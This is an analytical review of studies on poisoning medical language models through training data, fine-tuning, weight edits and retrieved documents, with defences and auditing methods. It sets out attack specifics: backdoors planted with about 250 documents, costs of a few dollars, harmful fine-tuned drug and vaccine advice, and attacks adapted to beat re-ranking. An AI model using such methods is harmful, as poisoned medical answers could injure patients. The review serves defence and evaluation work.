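Press accounts give another figure for the same level of poisoning. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, and Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* describes those answers as harmful. Neither gives the clean model's rate alongside it, so the figure does not show how much harm the poisoning added.

#### From 0.001% to 2,000 articles

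A share of 0.001% is one part in 100,000. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the calculation is:

100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 poisoned tokens

1,000,000 ÷ 500 tokens per article = 2,000 articles

The paper's figure of 2,000 articles works out to about 500 tokens each. At the 600-token average, there would be closer to 1,700 articles. Tangermann puts the cost of generating the articles at five US dollars.

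Alber and colleagues extended the calculation to Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Poisoning 0.001% of those tokens would take 40,000 articles, or 20 million tokens, and cost under $100. This assumes that the number of poisoned articles must grow in proportion to the training data. If the number of articles matters rather than their share, 2,000 might still be enough for the larger model.

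Both totals count articles that the experiment placed directly in the training data. An attacker who posts false articles online needs a crawler to collect them and the developer's filters to keep them, so the attacker might have to post far more than 2,000 articles for 2,000 to reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public discussion pages offer a practical way to plant text at web scale, and introduces a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering.

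#### Unchanged exam scores

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so an ordinary exam would not have detected the poisoning. The benchmarks contain between 265 and 4,183 questions, and on the smallest, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, enough to hide a small decline. General medical exams also probably include few questions about any one targeted topic. They are multiple-choice, while the reviewers judged the model's free-form responses.

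Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They told a poisoned model to follow the best evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from a library of 23 million, and fine-tuned another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. The first two might work better on a commercial assistant, which has learned to follow instructions and use supplied documents. The fine-tuning result is more troubling for a hospital that hopes to repair a poisoned model with its own clean data, though the model in that test had a hundred times as much poison as the 0.001% model.

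### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether larger training sets protect a model by diluting the poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

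The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The test did not involve medical advice, and a doctor would notice gibberish much sooner than a plausible but wrong dose.

The team had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so gibberish scores high. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed.

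Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet the attack worked about as well. For this kind of backdoor, developers can't assume that a larger dataset will protect a model.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether more clean training would remove a backdoor. They used Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the data. In at least some cases, the backdoor was still present when the clean training ended.

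Training aimed directly at the bad behaviour was more effective. Training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and comparable training nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. But the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was a switch to German, while a hospital with a suspect model doesn't know whether to train against bad vaccine advice, missed drug interactions or something else. The team also did not put its models through the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, so the results don't show how many such backdoors would survive it and reach a buyer.

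### Poisoned answers to patient notes

An attacker may control a much larger share of the data in fine-tuning than in pretraining. For fine-tuned models, the first attack scenario in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is that someone maliciously fine-tunes an open model and distributes it for others to use. This attacker could make every training example harmful.

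The researchers used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. GPT-4 shortened the notes, and the researchers generated a normal and a harmful response to each note for three tasks. The harmful responses advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed the dangerous combination of ibuprofen and warfarin, or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans. They also gave reasons, which made them more like advice a busy doctor might accept. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 notes and tested them on the remaining 200.

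The table shows the share of test patients for whom each model recommended the vaccine or the dangerous drug combination. PMC-Llama is a medical model, and the others are general-purpose.

| Model | Vaccine, before fine-tuning | Vaccine, clean fine-tuning | Vaccine, poisoned fine-tuning | Drug combination, clean fine-tuning | Drug combination, poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
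| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 100% | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.0% | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0% | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

The results for Llama-2 70B show why the clean fine-tuned model is the right control. The original model rarely recommended the vaccine, so the poisoned model's recommendation rate was only 5.5 percentage points lower. It was 84 points lower than the clean fine-tuned model's rate.

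Poisoning also led the models to recommend more unnecessary scans. The clean version of GPT-4o recommended an MRI for 45.5% of patients and the poisoned version for 97%. The harmful behaviour also appeared with patient summaries from published case reports, which were not in the fine-tuning data, so the effect was not limited to the wording or patients of one hospital.

Yang and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o three medical benchmarks and concluded that poisoning had little or no effect on general performance. That is broadly right, but some poisoned models scored lower than their clean counterparts. The model that learned to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart. The model that learned to prescribe the dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a test based on research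 abstracts, compared with 67.7%. The published standard errors suggest that chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain either gap. Variation between training runs still might, since the standard errors do not include it. The model that learned to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three tests.

Even the 6.5-point gap would be hard for a buyer to detect, because the researchers found it by comparing the model with a matching model trained on clean data. A buyer would see only a score of 61.2%, which might mean the model is mediocre at that test. Someone who asked the same model to prescribe for a few dozen patients would have found the dangerous combination quickly.

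### Share or number?

Yang and colleagues found that harmful recommendations became more common as they raised the percentage of poisoned training examples. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off at around 75%. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, while their share of the training data hardly did. A developer could therefore reach very different conclusions about how much poisoned data is tolerable, depending on which paper they used.

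Part of the conflict comes from the design of the medical experiment. Its training set always contained 1,000 notes, so raising the poisoned share from 50% to 100% also raised the number of poisoned notes from 500 to 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number. In the backdoor experiments, the researchers separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text.

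The trigger plausibly explains the rest. In the medical experiment, the input contains no signal for when to give the harmful answer. If half of the training examples recommend a vaccine and half advise against it for similar patients, they train the model toward opposite answers, and adding clean examples should make the correct one more likely. With a backdoor, the clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them shapes how the model behaves without the trigger but does little to weaken its response to the trigger.

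Souly and colleagues' own fine-tuning tests fit this account. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. But most of the added examples were harmless requests unrelated to the planted behaviour. The number of examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

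Poisoning without triggers also provides some support. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued a model's pretraining on pairs of true and false claims at different ratios. When the false versions made up 50% to 100%, over 55% of the model's answers changed from correct to false. The changes were abrupt, though, which suggests a tipping point rather than a change in proportion to the ratio in the data.

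#### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The most direct evidence about triggers comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026), in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. The researchers told a model to answer in German and had it produce lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of those lists, which contained no German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists made for other users to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

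Without clean examples, the model has no way to tell whether the name or the number task goes with the hidden trait. Clean examples of the same task, without the name, point to the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula, in which L is the share of the trait that the model picks up:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data that matches it exactly. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to 76%. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned lists, L is 25%,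 because clean examples can't make up for too few poisoned ones.

The formula describes the general pattern but not the exact results, and it doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned lists worked without clean data in another model. But the experiments show that neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough on its own to predict how strong a backdoor will be. In a fixed set of 30,000 examples, the German response was strongest when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were. The same share could also produce a strong backdoor in a large dataset and none in a small one.

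When the researchers removed the names from all examples, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried, so the trigger was essential in this experiment. This result is weaker evidence about medical falsehoods, because number lists that contain no German teach German very indirectly, while a false article about vaccines states its claim openly.

One earlier result does not fit the trigger explanation. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, who planted a backdoor through the human ratings used to train a model. The backdoor had a trigger but still failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned, so the stage of training seems to matter as well.

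The effect of untriggered medical falsehoods may depend on their share of the training text about the same subject. Most of the 100 billion tokens in Alber and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with vaccines, so the 2,000 false articles made up much more than 0.001% of the training text about vaccines. If so, a falsehood about a rarely discussed drug would take fewer articles to plant than one about high blood pressure. The drug names the team counted were among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while terms for blood pressure, stroke and depression were among the most common.

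A proper test would plant the same false medical claim with and without a trigger, and separately vary the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text on the subject. The backdoor study varied the amount of clean data but always used a trigger, while the patient-note study used no trigger but kept the total amount of training data fixed. The trigger probably explains much of their disagreement, but neither experiment can establish that.

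Until somebody runs such a test, a developer's assurance that only a tiny percentage of the training data could be false means little. A buyer should ask how many documents an outsider could have contributed on a particular drug or disease. Training a model only on a suspicious batch of data is also an unsafe way to test it, since the batch may have no effect until it is mixed with the clean data.

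### Larger models and practical decisions

Alber and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than most commercial assistants. In October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu tested untriggered falsehoods on eight open models with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters. The models were all general-purpose and the falsehoods were about capital cities, but the experiment addresses whether a model that has learned a false fact will act on it, which matters in medicine.

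The researchers trained the models on 1,000 false statements about the capital of each targeted country, and trained the controls on true statements in the same positions. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, and the 48-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than the rest. The researchers then asked each model yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a particular group of cities. A simple program used the answers to pick one city out of eight.

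The program chose the false capital much less often than expected from the direct questions, only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the controls. But overall accuracy fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because the poisoned models' answers also led the program to cities unrelated to the false statements.

Some decisions changed even when the direct answer was still correct. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. A tester who only asks whether warfarin interacts with an antibiotic could miss the same kind of damage. The tester should also describe to the model a patient who takes warfarin and has an infection, and check what it prescribes.

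Retraining a poisoned model on the truth can correct a fact without correcting the decisions that depend on it. In one study, researchers replaced true statements in the training data with false ones and later trained the models on the truth. The models then preferred the correct capital at least 96.4% of the time, but the program chose correctly in 10.8% of games, worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models that received the same correction reached 88.4%. The result comes from one family of small models, and they kept most of their ability to decide correctly when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. Still, a vendor that retrains a poisoned model should not rely on the question that first exposed the fault to confirm the repair.

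A separate test trained a model on real misinformation. Facebook posts from January 2020 claimed that Australian police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that summer's bushfires. Police had actually charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 accounts repeated the number 183. Similarly, searching a medical model's answers for a false dose planted in its training data could miss answers that repeat the false advice with a different number.

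### Editing the weights

An attacker who has the model file can edit the model directly instead of poisoning its training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an early demonstration, PoisonGPT, whose creators edited the open model GPT-J to spread misinformation and uploaded it to a public site for anyone to download.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to medicine. Some layers of a language model store associations, such as the link between insulin and high blood sugar. The researchers calculated a change to one such layer, about 1.1% of the model's weights, that replaced a true association with a false one. They tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. After each edit, the model was much more likely to complete a sentence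 with the false claim, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. Its perplexity on ordinary text did not change.

They also wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited Llama-3 8B to reflect these statements. The edited model gave a different answer from the original 36% of the time. Some of the original answers may already have been wrong, so the exam score did not necessarily fall by 36 points.

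Han and colleagues compared their edits with fine-tuning on the false statements. Editing inserted the false statements more reliably and affected unrelated answers less, which would make the tampering harder to notice in general use. Reviewing the original training data would not reveal the tampering either, because the false statements were never in it.

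## Testing systems that look up medical documents

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's training data or weights may still be able to tamper with the documents it searches. This is easier to test for than poisoned weights, because a tester can plant a false document in a copy of a drug library, ask the model questions, and then remove it. But a document passes through several steps before it affects an answer, and many published tests skip some of them.

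### From document to answer

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps in answering a question from documents. Software first splits each document into short passages, since a whole guideline is too long to search precisely. A search program then converts the doctor's question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A slower program, the re-ranker, compares each of these passages with the question and keeps the few that answer it best. Finally, the model receives the question and the remaining passages and writes the answer.

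A false document can change the system's answer only if it gets through splitting, search and re-ranking, and the model then relies on it. Splitting may scatter a false claim about warfarin over several passages, none of which looks relevant on its own. The search may rank other passages higher, the re-ranker may discard the false one, or the model may receive it and still give the correct warning.

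Nie and colleagues measure the loss from splitting with a ratio:

signal retention = best passage's similarity to the question ÷ whole document's similarity to the question

A ratio near 1 means that at least one passage is about as easy to find as the whole document. For the later steps, the tester can simply count. Suppose a tester plants one false warfarin entry and asks 200 questions about the drug. The search returns a passage from the entry for 120 questions, the re-ranker keeps it for 60, and the model gives the false reassurance for 45. The attack success rate is 22.5%, which breaks down as:

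60% found × 50% kept × 75% believed = 22.5%

The breakdown matters because another system could reach the same 22.5% with a search that rarely finds the planted entry and a model that nearly always follows it. A hospital using that system would depend on its search settings for protection, and an update to them could suddenly expose the weakness. The control run, without the planted entry, also shows whether the entry pushed the correct passage out of the results.

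Testers also need to check the planted text, because ignoring an absurd document is weak evidence that a model can resist poisoning. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) pairs poisoned exam questions with clean ones of matched difficulty. In a blinded audit, human reviewers judged 93.9% of the planted texts to be plausible and to support a wrong answer.

### What models do with a false document

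The last step is the easiest to study alone. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, skipped the search and gave documents directly to six models. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The questions came from two public test collections in which human assessors had labelled web pages as helpful or harmful. The team added false documents written by a language model, some of them rewrites of existing pages and others articles invented to support the wrong answer.

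The table shows how often each model reached the correct conclusion about a treatment when the question was neutral and the model received at most one document.

| Model | General health: no document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Invented article | COVID-19: harmful page | COVID-19: invented article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
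| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% | 66.2% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% | 62.0% | 23.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% | 63.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 57.9% | 19.2% |

The harmful pages are ordinary web pages that people wrote, and just one of them brought every model's accuracy on general health questions below 45%. Rewriting such pages with a language model made them less damaging. GPT-4.1 answered 60.7% of questions correctly with one type of rewrite and 37.7% with the original pages.

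Models resisted false documents about COVID-19 better than false documents on other topics. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them more to resist pandemic misinformation. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 did no better on the COVID-19 questions than on the others when it had no documents. A hospital should therefore be wary of a vendor who demonstrates resistance to vaccine myths but not to false claims about ordinary drugs.

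The published error ranges are too narrow because the calculation counts 229 documents about 27 questions as 229 independent cases. The gaps in the table are large enough to remain clear with wider ranges, but small differences between models may be due to chance.

#### Mixing true and false documents

Real systems usually give the model several passages. When GPT-4.1 received only an invented article on general health, it was right 1.7% of the time. When it also received a helpful page, it was right 39.1% of the time with the helpful page first and 45.0% with it second. Order made little difference, and the two ranges mostly overlap.

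With the same question wording and no documents, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time. One correct page recovered less than half of the accuracy lost from that baseline. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence can preserve a model's accuracy, but this overstates the effect of a single helpful page.

The ratio of helpful to false passages mattered much more. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. With eight passages from invented articles and two helpful ones, its accuracy on general health questions fell to 4.35%, even when the question hinted at the correct answer. The percentages fit totals of 23 general and 16 COVID-19 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by about four to six percentage points. Whichever type of passage was in the majority always came first, so this experiment cannot fully separate the effect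 of number from the effect of position.

#### Leading questions

The team also asked each question in two leading forms, one presupposing the right answer and the other the wrong one, for instance by attributing a false claim to the user's doctor. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions was 92.5% with the first form and 66.7% with the second. Adding a helpful page raised the lower figure to 93.0%.

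The paper describes this pattern as the same across models and datasets, but its results include exceptions. With helpful COVID-19 pages, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the question's wording favoured the truth and 95.8% when it favoured the error. Testers should include leading questions without assuming which way they will shift a particular model's answers.

Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged all the answers. A second model largely agreed with it (kappa of 0.90 and 0.82 on the two collections), but clinicians did not check either model's judgments. Gemini assessed only whether an answer endorsed the treatment, so an answer could count as correct and still include a dangerous dose.

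### X-rays and their reports

Some systems search images as well as text. Given a chest X-ray, they find a similar one in a database and pass it to the model along with its written report. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added false records to such databases, keeping them below 1% of each database. They tested the full process, including the search, and compared the results with those from retrieval without the false records and from no retrieval.

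The table covers yes-or-no questions about X-rays from one hospital database. The scores are rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. The poisoned column averages the published results for two search programs.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean database | Poisoned database | Only questions where the search returned a false record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.0 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 14.0 |
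| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 31.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 66.0 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 23.3 |

Four of the five models still did better with the poisoned database than with no database, because most searches returned genuine records. A hospital that looked only at average scores might conclude that retrieval was working. LLaVA-Med, a specialised medical model, gained nothing from clean retrieval on this task and lost 12.5 points with the poisoned database.

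The average loss across all tasks was 8.78%, a figure that depends on how often the search returned a false record. The last column shows results only for the questions where it did. Those questions may have been harder to begin with, so a fairer comparison would give the model clean records for the same questions.

The clean baseline has a similar problem because it averages scores across several search programs. On another X-ray task, Gemini 2.5 scored 76.1 with poisoned records and one search program, higher than its clean average of 72.6. This is probably because that program was better than the others, not because poisoning helped.

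### When splitting and re-ranking stop the attack

Nie and colleagues show how much a simplified test can exaggerate the danger of poisoning. They tested three published poisoning attacks on six models, using general-knowledge questions. The attacks succeeded about 84% to 96% of the time when the system searched whole documents without re-ranking the results, but 12% to 37% of the time when it split the documents and re-ranked the results.

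The attacks relied on making a whole document look relevant. When the system cut documents into pieces of 128 characters, roughly a sentence, the piece most similar to the question typically retained only 30% to 34% of the whole document's similarity. For all 100 documents tested for each attack, this share was below 70%, the level at which the re-ranker reliably kept a passage.

Even the low attack success rates may be too high. In one test, Qwen3-Max was right 58.15% of the time with clean documents and 58.07% with poisoned ones, but the reported attack success rate was 12.33%. Some of these successes may be mistakes the model would have made anyway, and the paper doesn't report how often it gave the attacker's answer without poisoning. The scoring also allowed an answer to count as both correct and successfully attacked. In the simple setup, GPT-4o's two rates add up to 120.8%, so at least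 a fifth of its answers counted as both. A doctor would want to know whether such an answer endorsed the false claim or only mentioned it.

Splitting and re-ranking aren't a dependable defence, however. When Nie and colleagues adapted the attack to the full process, it succeeded about 89% to 96% of the time. Combining very small passages with a different way of representing them only reduced this to between 70% and 77%.

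Amirshahi and colleagues also ran one test with splitting and re-ranking, in which false passages made up 92% to 94% of the top ten results. They used one of the same re-rankers, MonoT5, but their passages were 512 words long, enough to hold a complete argument. Their collection was also unrealistic, with six false documents for every helpful one. False documents made up 77% to 79% of the collection before any ranking, so the re-ranker increased a share that was already high. A hospital needs to test its own settings, using both a published attack and plausible false pages that answer the question directly.

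### Clinics' web pages and an invented disease

A consumer chatbot that searches the open web retrieves bad material that nobody planted for a test. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 540 queries from five cities to six chatbots, asking about stem cell treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links they collected, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

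The share of links to sellers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Differences this large suggest that developers can greatly reduce the problem by choosing sources differently. The study counted links, though, so a high share doesn't prove that the answers recommended the treatments.

These pages are mostly marketing that the clinics would publish even if chatbots did not exist. But 17.3% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics created stem cell pages purely to appear in related searches. That is closer to poisoning because it manipulates search results, although the clinics aim to attract patients, not to make a model give a particular false answer.

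Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screen use. In early 2024 her team posted two blog entries and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

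The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that the text stated the paper was made up, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. She consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit any harm. Other researchers still cited the work, and one peer-reviewed article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real.

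An earlier study found that models sometimes elaborate on invented medical terms that appear nowhere else, so a confident reply to a direct question about bixonimania might have nothing to do with the planted pages. It is stronger evidence when a chatbot brings up the name unprompted, because it must have got the name from somewhere. Osmanovic Thunström saw this happen when she described only symptoms, though the chatbot first went through conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions.

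She attributes the result to training data. But Copilot repeated the claim within a few months of the first posts, so a live web search is at least as likely an explanation. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have helped show which was responsible. The difference matters because taking down a page does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Chatbots give much bad advice without any marketing or sabotage. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five categories, including cancer and vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers planted no false documents, yet half of the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Even when a control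 run ties an error to a false document, testers need evidence of who wrote the document and why before they can call it a deliberate attack.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to restrict the search to sources that the hospital has chosen. This would keep out the clinics' pages and the blog posts about bixonimania, and it adds no work when the system answers a question. But the article that cited bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so a library of journal articles could have included it. Libraries also go out of date. According to a post on the BMJ's blogs, researchers asked ChatGPT to analyse 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers, and it never flagged a retraction. The hospital therefore needs software that finds and removes retracted papers. It can't restrict patient charts in the same way, because doctors need the letters that other hospitals send.

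Filters are meant to remove suspicious documents before or during the search, such as those that resemble nothing else in the collection or those with an image that doesn't match its report. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried three such filters on their medical database, and false records reached the search results about as often as without them. Plausible false reports look much like real ones, and measuring how unusual a document is doesn't show whether its diagnosis is right.

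Cross-checking compares passages with each other or with information from the model's training. In one version, *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), the model answers with all the passages, then again with each passage left out in turn. The software looks for passages whose removal substantially changes the answer or makes the model more certain, and discards the most suspicious one before the final answer. On general-knowledge questions with up to 30% poisoning, this reduced the measured attack success rate to zero.

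With five passages, the method needs six runs of the model before the final answer, which is expensive for a hospital handling thousands of questions a day. It might also discard a warning the doctor needs. If four passages discuss warfarin in general and only one mentions the antibiotic, removing that one will change the answer most, so the software might treat it as the false passage. Two false passages that agree could also go undetected, because removing either would leave the answer unchanged. A hospital can test for both errors with a few dozen cases.

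The result of zero also depends on the attack. Kumar and colleagues used false passages that a language model had written without tuning them to beat the search, and an ordinary keyword search with no added defence resisted most of them. They explicitly exclude several other attacks, including hidden instructions. Nie and colleagues tested four other defences, which filter passages or weigh them against other evidence, on their adapted attack, and it still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time. Nobody has shown that the leave-one-out method would do better against that attack, so a buyer should ask which attack a vendor used before comparing success rates.

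Tracing starts after someone notices a bad answer. In *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), the system records each question, the exact passages the model received, and its answer. An investigator then hides parts of those passages and runs the question again. If the false reassurance about warfarin disappears when one sentence is hidden, that sentence probably caused it. Staff can then correct the sentence and keep the rest of the entry, which may contain sound advice on dosing.

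This requires better records than many hospitals are likely to keep. A list of document titles isn't enough, because someone may have edited a document or split it differently since. The links in the answer aren't enough either. The BMJ post cites an analysis of 58,800 medical queries in which the models' own sources failed to support, or contradicted, 50% to 90% of the responses. An investigator who opened only the linked pages could easily miss the passage that led to the wrong answer. Before blaming anyone's edit, the investigator should repeat the question several times with the sentence and several times without it.

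## Checking a model for poisoning

A hospital that suspects poisoning usually has no clean version of the model to compare with the one it bought. Some checks need only the vendor's records, some involve asking the model questions, and others need the model file itself.

### Origin records

The easiest thing to ask for is a record of where the training data and weights came from. For data, a useful record names each dataset, when the developer collected it, and who could have added to it. Alber and colleagues did such a review when they sorted the datasets in The Pile for *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors usually remove vandalism, but they warn that vandalism may go unnoticed in less popular articles and that an attacker could time an edit to coincide with a crawl. A Wikipedia page about a rarely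 prescribed drug is therefore a weaker source than one about aspirin.

The weights need their own record, because an attacker can edit them without touching the training data, as Han and colleagues did. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a hospital can recalculate it and confirm that its copy matches the one the developer released. Fine-tuning or compressing a model creates a new file, so the record should include a hash for each version and the name of whoever made it. A matching hash doesn't rule out poisoning before the developer released the file.

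Hospitals should not confuse either record with a malware scan. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners look for malicious code, whereas a backdoor is behaviour the model has learned. A poisoned model can pass the scan because its file contains no malicious code.

### Screening fine-tuning data

A hospital that fine-tunes its own model has the data and can search it before training. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, describe a way to do this for models that sort text into categories, such as diagnoses. They first train a small temporary model on part of the data. They then take the training examples for one category, remove one word at a time, and measure how much the temporary model's score for that category falls:

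influence of a word = score with the word − score without it

They average this figure over all the examples that contain the word. The words with the highest averages become suspected triggers, and the software deletes every example in the category that contains one. The hospital trains its real model on what remains.

The medical tests only partly support the method. In one attack, a common symptom word pushed a diagnostic model towards hypertension. Screening reduced the attack's success rate in three models from 69–96% to 25–31%, which is still too high for use with patients. In another attack, eye-related words made a chatbot recommend particular medical providers. Screening reduced the success rate in seven chatbots from 31–100% to 0–52%. The highest remaining rate was in the largest chatbot, which had only 1 billion parameters.

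The tester must also guess which category the attacker is targeting, or repeat the process for every category. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the method flags some words even when the data is clean. In medicine, the most influential words are often the most informative, so the software might delete the asthma records that mention wheezing. Diagnostic accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points in the published tests, which is reassuring. But in one model it rose by 15 points, and deleting poisoned examples seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

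### Comparing answers with other models

A hospital with no access to a model's data or weights can put the same questions to several models and have clinicians review the disagreements. Abtahi and colleagues propose this in their MEDLEY framework. To check a clinical LLM, they would compare GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and specialised medical models. For a radiology system, they would also compare the current version with earlier ones. They describe these setups as theoretical and unvalidated, and have not assessed the cost.

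Clean models can disagree widely. Before any fine-tuning, the models that Yang and colleagues tested recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for between 8% and 100% of the same patients. A hospital that investigated every disagreement about vaccines would spend most of its time on differences that no attacker caused. Disagreement is a better warning sign when a model differs from the others on one drug but agrees with them on similar drugs.

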